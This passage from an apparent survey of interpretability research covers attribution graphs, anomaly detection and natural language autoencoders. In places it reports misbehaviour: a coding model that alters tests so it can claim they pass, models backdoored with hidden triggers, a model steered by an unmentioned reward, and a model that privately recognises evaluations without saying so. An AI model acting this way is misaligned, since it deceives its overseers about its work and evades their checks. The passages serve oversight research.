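where K_ℓ is the most that the layer can stretch a difference between two sets of activations. If every K_ℓ is 2, an early error can grow about a thousandfold in ten layers. For a story-writing model with 33 million weights, the bounds were informative for individual feed-forward layers but useless for the whole model. Much of the difficulty comes from interactions. The proof treats each unit as if one feature controlled it, but on average the strongest feature supplied only 30% of the total strength of the features acting on a unit.

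*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) stays closer to single outputs. It takes a mechanism found on one input and tries to prove that the mechanism persists when the numbers representing that input change slightly. The success rate was 90% with only 20 candidate tokens, but 40% with the full vocabulary, which required a looser bound. The guarantee doesn't cover replacing one word with another.

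### Estimates instead of guarantees

ARC considers proofs about large neural networks unworkable and wants to use best-guess estimates instead of worst-case guarantees. A heuristic explanation describes some structure in a calculation, and an estimator then calculates its estimate as if there were no other structure. This is how people estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are 0, although nobody has proved it.

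We can estimate the sum of 20 unknown digits as 20 × 4.5 = 90. If the first digit turns out to be 5, the estimate rises to 90.5. If the second is then 4, the estimate returns to 90. ARC uses an example like this to describe an estimator that revises its answer as it receives more arguments. For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, ARC's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees.

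By 2026, ARC was focusing on estimating a network's average behaviour over a distribution of inputs. A conjecture called the matching sampling principle holds that, for any network design, some method that works from the weights estimates this average at least as well as running the network on random inputs, when performance is averaged over random choices of the weights. Sampling takes about 1/ε² runs to reach a typical error of ε, so an error of 0.01 takes about 10,000 runs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method that is more efficient than sampling for wide networks with random weights. Layer by layer, it calculates the means of the activations, how they vary together and more complicated statistics of the same kind.

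Training adds structure that random networks lack, and an estimator for a trained network would need an explanation of that structure. ARC hopes to record that structure as it forms during training. The same researcher says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this.

These explanations would be long. One of ARC's researchers hopes that a network with a trillion weights will have a single explanation of roughly a trillion numbers, which would help answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question might need extra information roughly as long as the question itself. Suzuki and Wang estimate that someone reading nonstop could get through about 4 billion bits a year. At 16 bits per number, the explanation would take about 4,000 years to read. Software would use it instead, and the explanation of any one output could be short only because the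 large one already existed.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the centre's executive director describes the plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which the director calls "very likely to be true". The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which the director gives less than even odds. The director puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete at about 10%.

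### Whether an output arose for the usual reason

An explanation of this size could still help with a single output if software could use it to check whether the output arose for the usual reason. This kind of check is called mechanistic anomaly detection. Filan (2023) interviews Mark Xu of ARC about it as a possible way to warn that a model that has behaved well is about to turn against its users. Suppose a coding model usually reports that all tests passed because its program works, but once reports this because it altered the tests. The text is the same in both cases, so the software would have to detect that the usual explanation no longer applies.

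The threshold network shows why this is hard to define. Suppose x1 was 1 on every input we used to explain the network. Two explanations fit equally well: "x1 and at least one other input are 1" and "the weighted total is at least 3". The network also outputs 1 on 0111, which is an anomaly under the first explanation, because x1 is 0, but normal under the second. A detector needs a principled way to choose between them. If it picks the shorter one, its choice depends on the code we use to measure length.

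Some early evidence suggests that unusual mechanisms leave traces. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports significant interactions between features in models trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger is present. But according to the researcher at ARC, nobody has turned the general idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Some colleagues remain optimistic, though the work is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC tries to explain why models perform well.

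## Tracing the computation behind one output of a language model

A language model's output may have a short explanation in terms of internal features even if no short list of input features explains it. The argument has three premises. A model can represent millions of concepts, but only a few are relevant to any one piece of text, so few internal features should be active at once. Only some of those should affect the next token. If features influence one another mostly by addition, a single number can describe each connection. An explanation would then be a small graph leading from the prompt's words, through some recognisable features, to the output.

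*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that quantifies all three premises. The researchers, who work at the AI company Anthropic, call the explanations it produces attribution graphs. They applied the method to a small 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

### How many features are active

Neurons, the units inside a feed-forward layer, often respond to several unrelated concepts. One likely reason is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. To get units that are easier to interpret, researchers train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the layer using many more features than the layer has neurons, with few features active at a time.

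Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the list of numbers that the model holds for a token at layer ℓ, the feature activations a_ℓ and the imitated output ŷ_ℓ are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a_ℓ′, summed over all layers ℓ′ up to ℓ

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to 0. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ_ℓ and the real output, plus a penalty for active features.

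The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active per token on average. For Haiku, 235 out of 30 million were active. The penalty in training forces the features to be rarely active, so these low counts are not strong support for the first premise on their own. Better evidence is how well the few active features imitate the real layers, with a normalised error of about 11.5% in the small model and 21.7% in Haiku.

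The remaining error is hard to remove. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B, an open model. With 360 active features per token, the best one left 27% of the variance unexplained. Doubling the number of active features lowered this figure by about 9%, and doubling the number available lowered it by about 11%. If the first trend continued far beyond the range they tested, halving the error would take about 200 times as many active features, or more than 70,000 per token. A few hundred features therefore capture most of what the feed-forward layers do, but the rest doesn't seem to be sparse in the same way.

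The total also grows with the length of the prompt. At 235 active features per token, a prompt of 8,000 tokens has almost 1.9 million, if we count a feature separately at each position.

### A copy that is exact for one prompt

Replacing a model's feed-forward layers with the transcoder produces a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on prompts where the original small model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excludes very easy cases. The replacement model's most likely token matched the original's on half of these prompts.

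This is too inaccurate for explaining a particular output, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt:

1. At every layer and position, they add back the difference between the real feed-forward output and the transcoder's imitation. This error term is a fixed list of numbers.
2. They freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from the others, at their values from the original run.
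3. They also freeze the numbers by which the model divides its activations to rescale them.

The copy now gives exactly the same output as the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for this input, because the error terms are specific to it. The match is also not evidence that the features are good. If no features were active, the error terms would supply every feed-forward output and the copy would still be exact.

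Freezing these parts leaves the features' own thresholds as the only nonlinear steps, so the input to each feature is a plain sum. The attribution graph has a node for every token of the prompt, every active feature at every position, every error term and each likely next token. The edge from feature s to node t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is the combined weight of all the direct routes from s to t, including those through the frozen attention. For example, if a feature for the word "Digital" has an activation of 4, and its weight to a feature that promotes the letter D is 0.5, the edge is 2. The edges into a node add up to its total input.

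In one example, the small model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads through features that promote the word's first letter in the right position in the acronym, then to a feature that promotes "DAG". The researchers infer a feature's meaning from the texts that activate it most and the tokens it promotes.

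Training the transcoder takes a lot of computation, but it only has to be done once per model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it takes about 3,800 hours on an H100, a type of AI chip, for a model with 9 billion weights. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is free software that makes these graphs for models with up to 14 billion weights. By default, it explains the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer tokens cover 95% of the probability. It can also explain the difference between two logits.

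### How much of the output a graph explains

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To find the important ones, the method measures each node's influence on the output. It replaces every edge with its absolute value and rescales the edges so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If A is now the matrix of these rescaled edges, the total influence of each node on every other is

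B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A covers paths of one edge, A² covers paths of two, and so on. Because this measure ignores signs, two strong paths that cancel each other out both count as influential.

Two scores then measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes:

- **Completeness** is the share of a node's direct input that comes from tokens and features instead of error nodes, averaged over the nodes, with more weight for those that influence the output more.
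- **Replacement** is the share of the total influence on the output that goes all the way back to the prompt's tokens through features alone. The rest starts at an error node.

Suppose every node gets 90% of its input from tokens and features, and every path from the prompt to the output has five edges. Completeness is then 0.9, but replacement is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, because 10% of the remaining influence is lost to errors at each step.

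Shorter paths therefore raise the replacement score, and one advantage of cross-layer transcoders is that they shorten paths. An ordinary transcoder covers one layer, so the same concept often needs a new feature in each of several layers. On one prompt, cross-layer features shortened the average path from 3.7 edges to 2.3. On another, they raised the replacement score from 0.37 to 0.61, while the completeness score rose only from 0.78 to 0.80.

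Zhuo and colleagues' best transcoder had an average replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902 on 100 prompts. The replacement score means that, in a strong open model in late 2026, about 38% of the influence on the output still came from parts of the computation that the features don't explain.

These scores are for full graphs, which are too large to read. To shorten a graph, Ameisen and colleagues keep the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the influence, then prune the edges in a similar way. Deleted nodes now count as errors. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and lowers completeness by about a fifth. The results for one prompt, which asks for the acronym of an invented security group, show how completeness falls as the graph shrinks:

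| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

This partly supports the second premise. The 27 most influential nodes account for most of the completeness, but the rest is spread across many nodes, and raising the score from 0.70 to 0.87 takes more than four times as many nodes. Even the 55-node graph is a long explanation of a single token. If its nodes are features from a dictionary of ten million, just naming them takes about 1,000 bits, compared with about 17 for the token.

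Many pruned graphs are much larger, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers group similar features by hand into "supernodes" and draw a simplified diagram of the most interesting part. These diagrams are short enough to read easily, but the researchers deliberately don't measure how much of the output they explain, because the diagrams often omit dull but necessary parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem.

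### Testing the graphs with interventions

A graph can account for most of the influence in the local replacement model and still be wrong about the original model if the two work differently. To check for this, researchers change a feature in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph.

The graph for "36+59=" in Haiku has several parallel paths. One calculates the last digit from the 6 and the 9, and others estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the activations of the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 we would expect from 6 + 6.

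In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time and measured the effect on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

They also made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences compounded over later layers, where the direction of the effects became gradually less accurate and their size could become completely wrong. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test, although they imitated individual layers better. The third premise, that features combine simply, therefore holds fairly well over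 a few layers but not over the model's whole depth.

The successful examples are also weaker evidence than they seem. With attention frozen, an intervention is almost certain to confirm a direct edge, because it repeats the calculation that produced the edge. Only the intervention's indirect effects are a real test. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, and they tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to 0 changed the output too little. They suspect their features capture only part of each mechanism.

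A shorter graph can also be less faithful. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features and showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other across layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the repeated Copenhagen features into layer 1, so its graph doesn't show this reinforcement. If the original model relies on that reinforcement, the shorter explanation is wrong about how the model works.

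Zhuo and colleagues' results suggest why this problem may arise. Their transcoder used more features in the first few layers than we would expect from how hard those layers are to imitate. Features there can help with every later layer for little extra penalty, so training may favour short paths whether or not the original model has them.

### Prompts that the graphs fail to explain

Ameisen and colleagues give several prompts for which their graphs are of little use. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph correctly attributes this to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't explain why the model produced this word and not another. That explanation is in the attention pattern, which the method freezes.

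The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, where option B is 1945. The graph traces the answer "B" to the earlier "B" in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. The completeness and replacement scores don't count frozen attention as an error, so a graph could score 1 on both and still omit the most important step.

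Other graphs fail because of their error nodes. In one example, a user asks Haiku for a program that searches for passwords, disguising the request with jumbled spelling and capitalization, and Haiku refuses. Almost all the nodes on the jumbled words are error nodes, so we can't trace the refusal back to anything in the request. The transcoder probably approximates the model poorly here because the text is so unlike its training data. This is a problem for auditors, who may be most interested in unusual prompts.

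Sometimes the explanation is that a feature was inactive. Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku made up an answer, we may need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph includes only active features. The researchers found the relevant features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Without a comparison like this, they would have tens of millions of inactive features to consider.

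Features can also be too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The step we would call "say 'during'" is a group of features that varies from prompt to prompt, and larger transcoders split it even more finely. A person has to recognise that the features belong together, and Ameisen and colleagues found even "imperfect labels" useful for this. But they conclude that it is difficult to turn the graphs into a succinct story. Later work uses language models to write such summaries.

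### Adding attention to the graph

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the method to attention. How strongly an attention head at one position attends to another depends on a score,

score = qᵀ W k

where q and k are the lists of numbers at the two positions and W is a matrix of weights. We can write q and k as sums of features, plus a constant and an error, and multiply out the product. This gives one term for every pair of features, and the terms add up to the score. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph.

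This explains why Haiku predicts "Sally" after the second "Aunt". When the model processes the first "Sally", some heads attend to the word before it, because features for first names interact with features for titles such as "Aunt". The model can then mark "Sally" as an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because it is marked as the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers tested this by removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the calculation of attention in 3% to 10% of the heads. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other common names for aunts. They needed fewer than half as many heads if they froze the attention of the rest, probably because later heads otherwise compensate for the change.

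For the multiple-choice question, the heads were found to attend to an option that carries a "correct answer" feature. But error nodes still hide most of how the model identifies the correct option.

The extended graphs can also contradict a plausible guess about how a model reaches its answer. When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads respond if the colour and the object match, and others respond if they don't. Making "yellow" look more like "red" to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Haiku doesn't seem to recall the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question.

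Explaining attention makes the graphs longer. If 235 features are active at each of two positions, there are about 55,000 pairs for every head. Most may be negligible, but Kamath and colleagues call even a diagram with two kinds of interaction a "dramatic oversimplification". The scores also don't fully explain the attention pattern, because how much a head attends to one position depends on the scores of the others, and we may need to know why it did not attend elsewhere. To keep track of the heads, the researchers replaced the transcoders with features of the model's overall activations at each layer. Effects that pass through the feed-forward layers are then no longer linear, which makes the graphs harder to calculate than the original ones.

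Another solution is to replace the attention layers too. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces them with many simpler units, only a few of which are active at once. Combined with transcoders in a two-layer model, these units gave a clear graph of the kind of copying in the "Aunt Sally" prompt, but the model was too limited to show much else. In February 2026, OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University, announced "complete replacement models" that use this approach on the news page of its software package *Llamascopium*. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, anyone can now make such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion weights. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead retrains the original model to use less attention.

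### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

A learned dictionary never reconstructs the model's activations exactly, and because it is trained with a sparsity penalty, it is hard to tell how much of the sparsity comes from the model itself. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* avoids both problems by using the model's own neurons.

The study tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents". The researchers ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on the difference between the two verbs' logits, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost the whole difference, and removing only those neurons eliminated most of it. The model has about 460,000 feed-forward neurons for each token. Circuits made from learned features were no smaller than those made from neurons.

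Earlier studies found much larger neuron circuits for two reasons. Many measured the output of the feed-forward layer, after a matrix has mixed the neurons. Measuring each neuron before this step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Most also estimated each neuron's effect with Integrated Gradients, which is noisy in deep models. The new study instead treats the nonlinear steps as linear near the given input, much as attribution graphs do, and needs only one backward pass through the network. It uses this approximation only to choose the neurons, then tests the resulting circuit in the original model.

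These results are good evidence for the second premise, since nobody trained the neurons to be sparse. But the circuits explain only part of an output. The score compares only two forms of a verb, so it doesn't cover why the model predicted a verb at all. The 200 neurons were also chosen for their average effect over many sentences with the same structure. The count leaves out the attention layers, which carry information from the noun to the verb. Since a neuron can respond to several unrelated things, each of the 200 may also need a long description.

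### How many edges reproduce the whole prediction

In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model is needed to reproduce its full list of next-token probabilities. They tested ten models with 7 to 14 billion weights on up to 5,000 Wikipedia passages averaging 40 words.

In their graphs, a node is the state of one token partway through the model. An edge can be a feed-forward block acting on one token, the information that one attention head carries from one token to another, or a direct connection that passes a token's state on unchanged. Their method, s-Trace, works backward from the prediction:

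1. Run the model once and score each edge by its size relative to the other edges into the same node.
2. Start at the final state of the last token, and add the incoming edge with the highest score.
3. The node at the other end of this edge makes new edges available. Keep adding the highest-scoring available edge until the graph has s edges.
4. Set all the other edges to zero, run the model again and compare its predictions with the original ones.

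The comparison uses the total variation distance,

½ · Σ |P(v) − P_s(v)|

where P(v) and P_s(v) are the probabilities that the full model and the smaller graph give to token v. It is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

About 0.1% of the graph's edges recover the most likely token, and about 1% recover the tokens that make up the top 40% to 60% of the probability. Getting much beyond 60% takes roughly ten times as many edges as that. For an input of 100 tokens and a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, the full graph has 5,022,103 edges, so 0.1% is about 5,000 edges and 1% is about 50,000.

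These graphs are very sparse compared with the network, but very long for a person to read. Someone who spent one second on each edge would need almost an hour and a half for the smaller graph and 14 hours for the larger one, without learning what any of the edges mean.

The percentages also make the computation look sparser than it is, because more than 99% of the edges in the full graph belong to attention. In one of the models, feed-forward blocks made up about 20% of the edges in the 0.1% graph. If the same share holds for the 100-token example, about 1,000 of its 5,000 edges are feed-forward blocks, and the full graph has only about 3,100 of those. The explanation for a single token would then include about a third of the feed-forward blocks, each of which contains thousands of neurons.

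Smaller graphs may exist, since the method assumes that large edges are important and doesn't try other combinations. Ablating with zeros may also make the graphs larger than necessary, as it did in Miller and colleagues' tiny compiled model. But the edges that s-Trace selects do matter. The predictions changed greatly when the researchers removed those edges, except for the direct connections, which they always left in place.

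Some outputs need more of the network than others. The models used more edges when the most likely next token was a rare word and when they were uncertain about the next token, although the correlation with uncertainty averaged only 0.22. Passages that needed more edges in one model also tended to need more in the others, with an average correlation of 0.52.

Much of the smallest useful graph is also the same from one input to the next. With 0.1% of the edges kept, the graphs for two random inputs shared about half of their combined components, mostly in the early layers. If these components do the same thing each time, one description of them could be reused for many outputs, but Kervadec and colleagues measured only which components the graphs share.

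## Explanations in ordinary words

Even a pruned graph is hard to read, so researchers also look for explanations in plain sentences. Such an explanation may describe a traced graph or a single internal state (the model's activations for one token at one layer), or it may be the model's own account of its reasons. These three kinds can sound alike, but each must be accurate about something different.

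On the input 1111, the weighted total inside the threshold network is 5. The network's graph could be described as "x1 adds 2, the other inputs add 1 each, and the output switches on at 3". This description is faithful only if the graph matches the network and the words match the graph. "The total is 5" describes an internal state, so it only has to match the activation. It leaves out where the total came from and how large it had to be. "Because x1 is 1" is the kind of reason a model generates for its own answer. Such a reason should name something that made a difference to the output, but this one fails one test of that because the output stays at 1 when x1 is changed to 0.

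### Labelling the nodes of a graph

The diagrams that Ameisen and colleagues drew by hand have no known error ε, since they chose not to measure how much of the output the diagrams explain. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate the grouping and labelling. They use ordinary neurons in Llama 3.1 8B as the nodes:

1. Trace a graph for each prompt in a set of related prompts, and keep the neurons that contribute at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five likeliest next tokens.
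2. Give each neuron two profiles per prompt. The input profile records how much each token of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and the output profile records how much the neuron raised or lowered each candidate next token.
3. Group neurons whose profiles are similar.
4. Have a language model write several candidate labels for each group from its average profiles. A second model sees only a label and the prompts, and tries to predict the profiles. Keep the label whose predictions correlate best with the real values.

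People who grouped features by hand relied only on the text just around each feature, and the profiles replace that evidence. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

Two neurons count as similar only if both their input and output profiles match. The method takes the harmonic mean of the two similarities, so 0.9 for the inputs and 0.1 for the outputs gives 0.18, rather than the ordinary average of 0.5. This separates neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions. At most 0.1% of the pairs within a group had fully opposed effects, compared with 10% to 23% for standard clustering methods. The groups still overlap a good deal. With 64 groups, they scored only 0.19 on a common measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1. The researchers also chose the number of groups themselves.

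To compare the labels with human ones, Arora and colleagues used eight groups that people had already made for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. An expert wrote labels from the same information as the language model. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and real profiles:

| Profile | Expert's labels | Language model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.779 | 0.774 |
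| Output | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The comparison favours the language model, because it wrote 20 labels for each group and kept the one that scored highest on this same test. Even its labels fail to predict a third or more of the variation in the profiles, since a correlation of 0.8 accounts for only 64% of it.

Switching groups off is a better test of what they do. The model normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised the probability of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off most other groups had little effect.

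The labels were less reliable for a prompt in which a user in a hurry asks about five leftover pills. Llama gave harmful advice in 28% of its replies. Switching off a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the rate to 88%, as the label suggests, although a fifth of the replies no longer made sense. But switching off "medication safety deflection" lowered the rate to 0%, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" raised it to 56%, both the opposite of what the labels suggest.

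The result is short enough to read. It has at most 64 labels of a few words each, and the published diagram has 50 edges. But the experiments change one group at a time, so they don't show whether the labelled groups together are enough to reproduce the output.

### Turning an activation into text

A natural language autoencoder skips the graph and describes an activation directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic. It uses two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor sees only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is the rebuilt version, training minimises

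loss = E[‖h − ĥ‖²]

The researchers report the share of variance explained,

1 − loss / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

where h̄ is the average activation. This is Eshbaugh's score for surrogates applied to activations, so 1 again means a perfect match.

The loss does not require readable text, and in early experiments some verbalisers began producing garbled strings while reconstruction kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on another model's summaries of ordinary text, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbaliser for texts that led to good reconstructions and penalised it for moving too far from its starting style. The finished pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

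To test whether the texts describe something the model uses, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited them. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the text for the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt an activation from each version of the text, and added the difference between the two to the model's real activation. This steering worked about half the time. Replacing the real activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text did not change the rhyme.

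A second edit is more convincing because the new text doesn't contain the new answer. A system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text and steered Opus with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect.

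### How short the text can be

Each description can run to almost 500 tokens and covers one activation, at a single layer and position. Even at one bit per letter, that is roughly 2,000 bits, over a hundred times as many as it takes to name the next token. Describing every position of an 8,000-token prompt at one layer would take up to 4 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every position in texts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

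They also rewrote the texts to test what the reconstructor depends on. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French lowered the variance explained only slightly. Cutting them to two or three sentences lowered it substantially, and even the full texts leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. The researchers expected the drop, since a summary discards information, but it matters for anyone who hopes to capture an internal state in a sentence or two.

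This doesn't set a minimum length. The reconstructor had learned from long texts, and a pair trained from the start on two-sentence texts might write better ones. An explanation of one output also needs only the part of the activation that affects that output. But the loss doesn't separate that part from the rest, so short texts trained with it may describe the wrong part. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that reconstructing activations better does not necessarily mean reconstructing the model's behaviour better.

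Another way to use fewer words is to average the activations over many positions and describe the average. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that this works only for information that is spread over many positions. When a model had invented a fact, the descriptions revealed this more often as the averaging window grew, until the window was longer than the invented passage. When a model was keeping a word secret, the word appeared mainly in descriptions from the start of its reply, and averaging hid it.

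### Text that identifies an activation without describing it

A text can allow perfect reconstruction and still be false. The parity network with four counting units has only five possible sets of activations, one for each number of 1s in the input. Suppose the verbaliser writes "a text about Paris" when there are four 1s, "a text about Rome" when there are three, and so on. The reconstructor can learn this code and rebuild every activation exactly, giving zero loss even though every description is false.

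In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in general terms that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to identify the activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly. An early result by Chalnev, cited in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), fits this argument. Texts from a similar system could be used to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers were better than the texts at sorting the same activations into categories.

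Real verbalisers write many false sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalisers' texts often get the theme right but the details wrong, for example by naming a historical source that does not appear in the passage. They advise reading for repeated themes, because claims that recur at several neighbouring positions are more likely to be true.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in their explanations were unsupported or contradicted by the text the model had read. In one case the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the verbaliser produced three wrong names: "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The last two share letters with the real surname,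 which may be why they help the reconstructor.

These percentages may overstate the problem, because a guess about what comes next counts as unsupported even if the activation encodes it. The verbaliser's texts were also informative enough that a language model that saw nothing else could pick the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. But when Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders, unsupported claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims during training, so more training doesn't seem to solve the problem in either case.

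The loss also fails to reward some true statements. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The text "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right still average to zero, so the reconstructor's best guess does not improve. Their alternative rewards a text for helping to recover the activation from a noisy copy, and "horizontal" is useful for that. In their tests, false claims increased less during training with this alternative.

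In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested individual claims by replacing each with a false alternative and rebuilding the activation. For one released autoencoder, only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made a detectable difference. This is a lower limit, because the same kind of test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but failed when Dingeto hid the content words, which suggests that it depends on the general topic.

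Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial stories in which every fact was known. In all five standard runs, the pair developed private codes like the one about Paris and Rome. The reconstructor relied on certain false words, while a separately trained reconstructor mostly ignored them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing did little damage in the Claude autoencoders, and took this as evidence that there was little sign of such codes. But a paraphrase keeps names and topics, so it would not break a code in which "Paris" stands for something else.

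Rewarding true claims directly helps somewhat. Bazzani and Mossing had a language model check the claims during the last 50 steps of training, which made the texts substantially more accurate. When the model checked claims throughout training, the texts became vague and full of hedges.

### Reading the state or guessing from the prompt

Even when the text is true, it may reveal nothing about the model's internals, because the verbaliser could be working out what the prompt said and drawing its own conclusions. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with two earlier methods. One task was to name a country's currency from an activation for that country. Over six such tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, the better method averaged 64%, and so did the same model given only the original prompt. With another model, the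 prompt alone did better, by 68% to 61%.

Li and colleagues then gave the verbaliser facts that the model under study lacked. The verbaliser tended to answer from its own information, so its answers described the wrong model.

The problem is worse for activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about an activation. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) points out that it is hard to separate what the activation encodes from what the oracle learned in training. The question also gives the oracle a clue to build an answer from, whereas an autoencoder gets no question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by about 10%. When they asked one why a model had given a certain answer about electronic locks, it made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

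There is also evidence that these texts contain information missing from the model's own answers. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a writer's age group, native language or historical period. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, it did better from the verbaliser's texts for a few of its own activations than from the document. So its activations held information that it didn't use when answering from the document. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the document alone, so the information could be found without the verbaliser.

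The most relevant test for an auditor is whether the texts show when a model suspects it is being evaluated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the texts at 50 random positions in each of many replies by Opus 4.6. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the texts mentioned a test in more than 5% of replies, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned one itself. The rate was 4% for real coding sessions, where the two flagged conversations were about designing evaluations. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, and steering the model toward thinking about tests raised it. The texts changed in the expected direction each time, though nobody can check directly what the model represents. They also missed cases, since in a blackmail scenario the model openly mentioned a test more often than the texts did.

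### Knowing what is in the state is not knowing why

A list of what an activation contains may still leave out what caused the output. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd behaviours from real conversations and found their causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program whose function `randomNum(max, min)` adds `min` to a random number below `max`, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, it made this mistake in 1 of 30.

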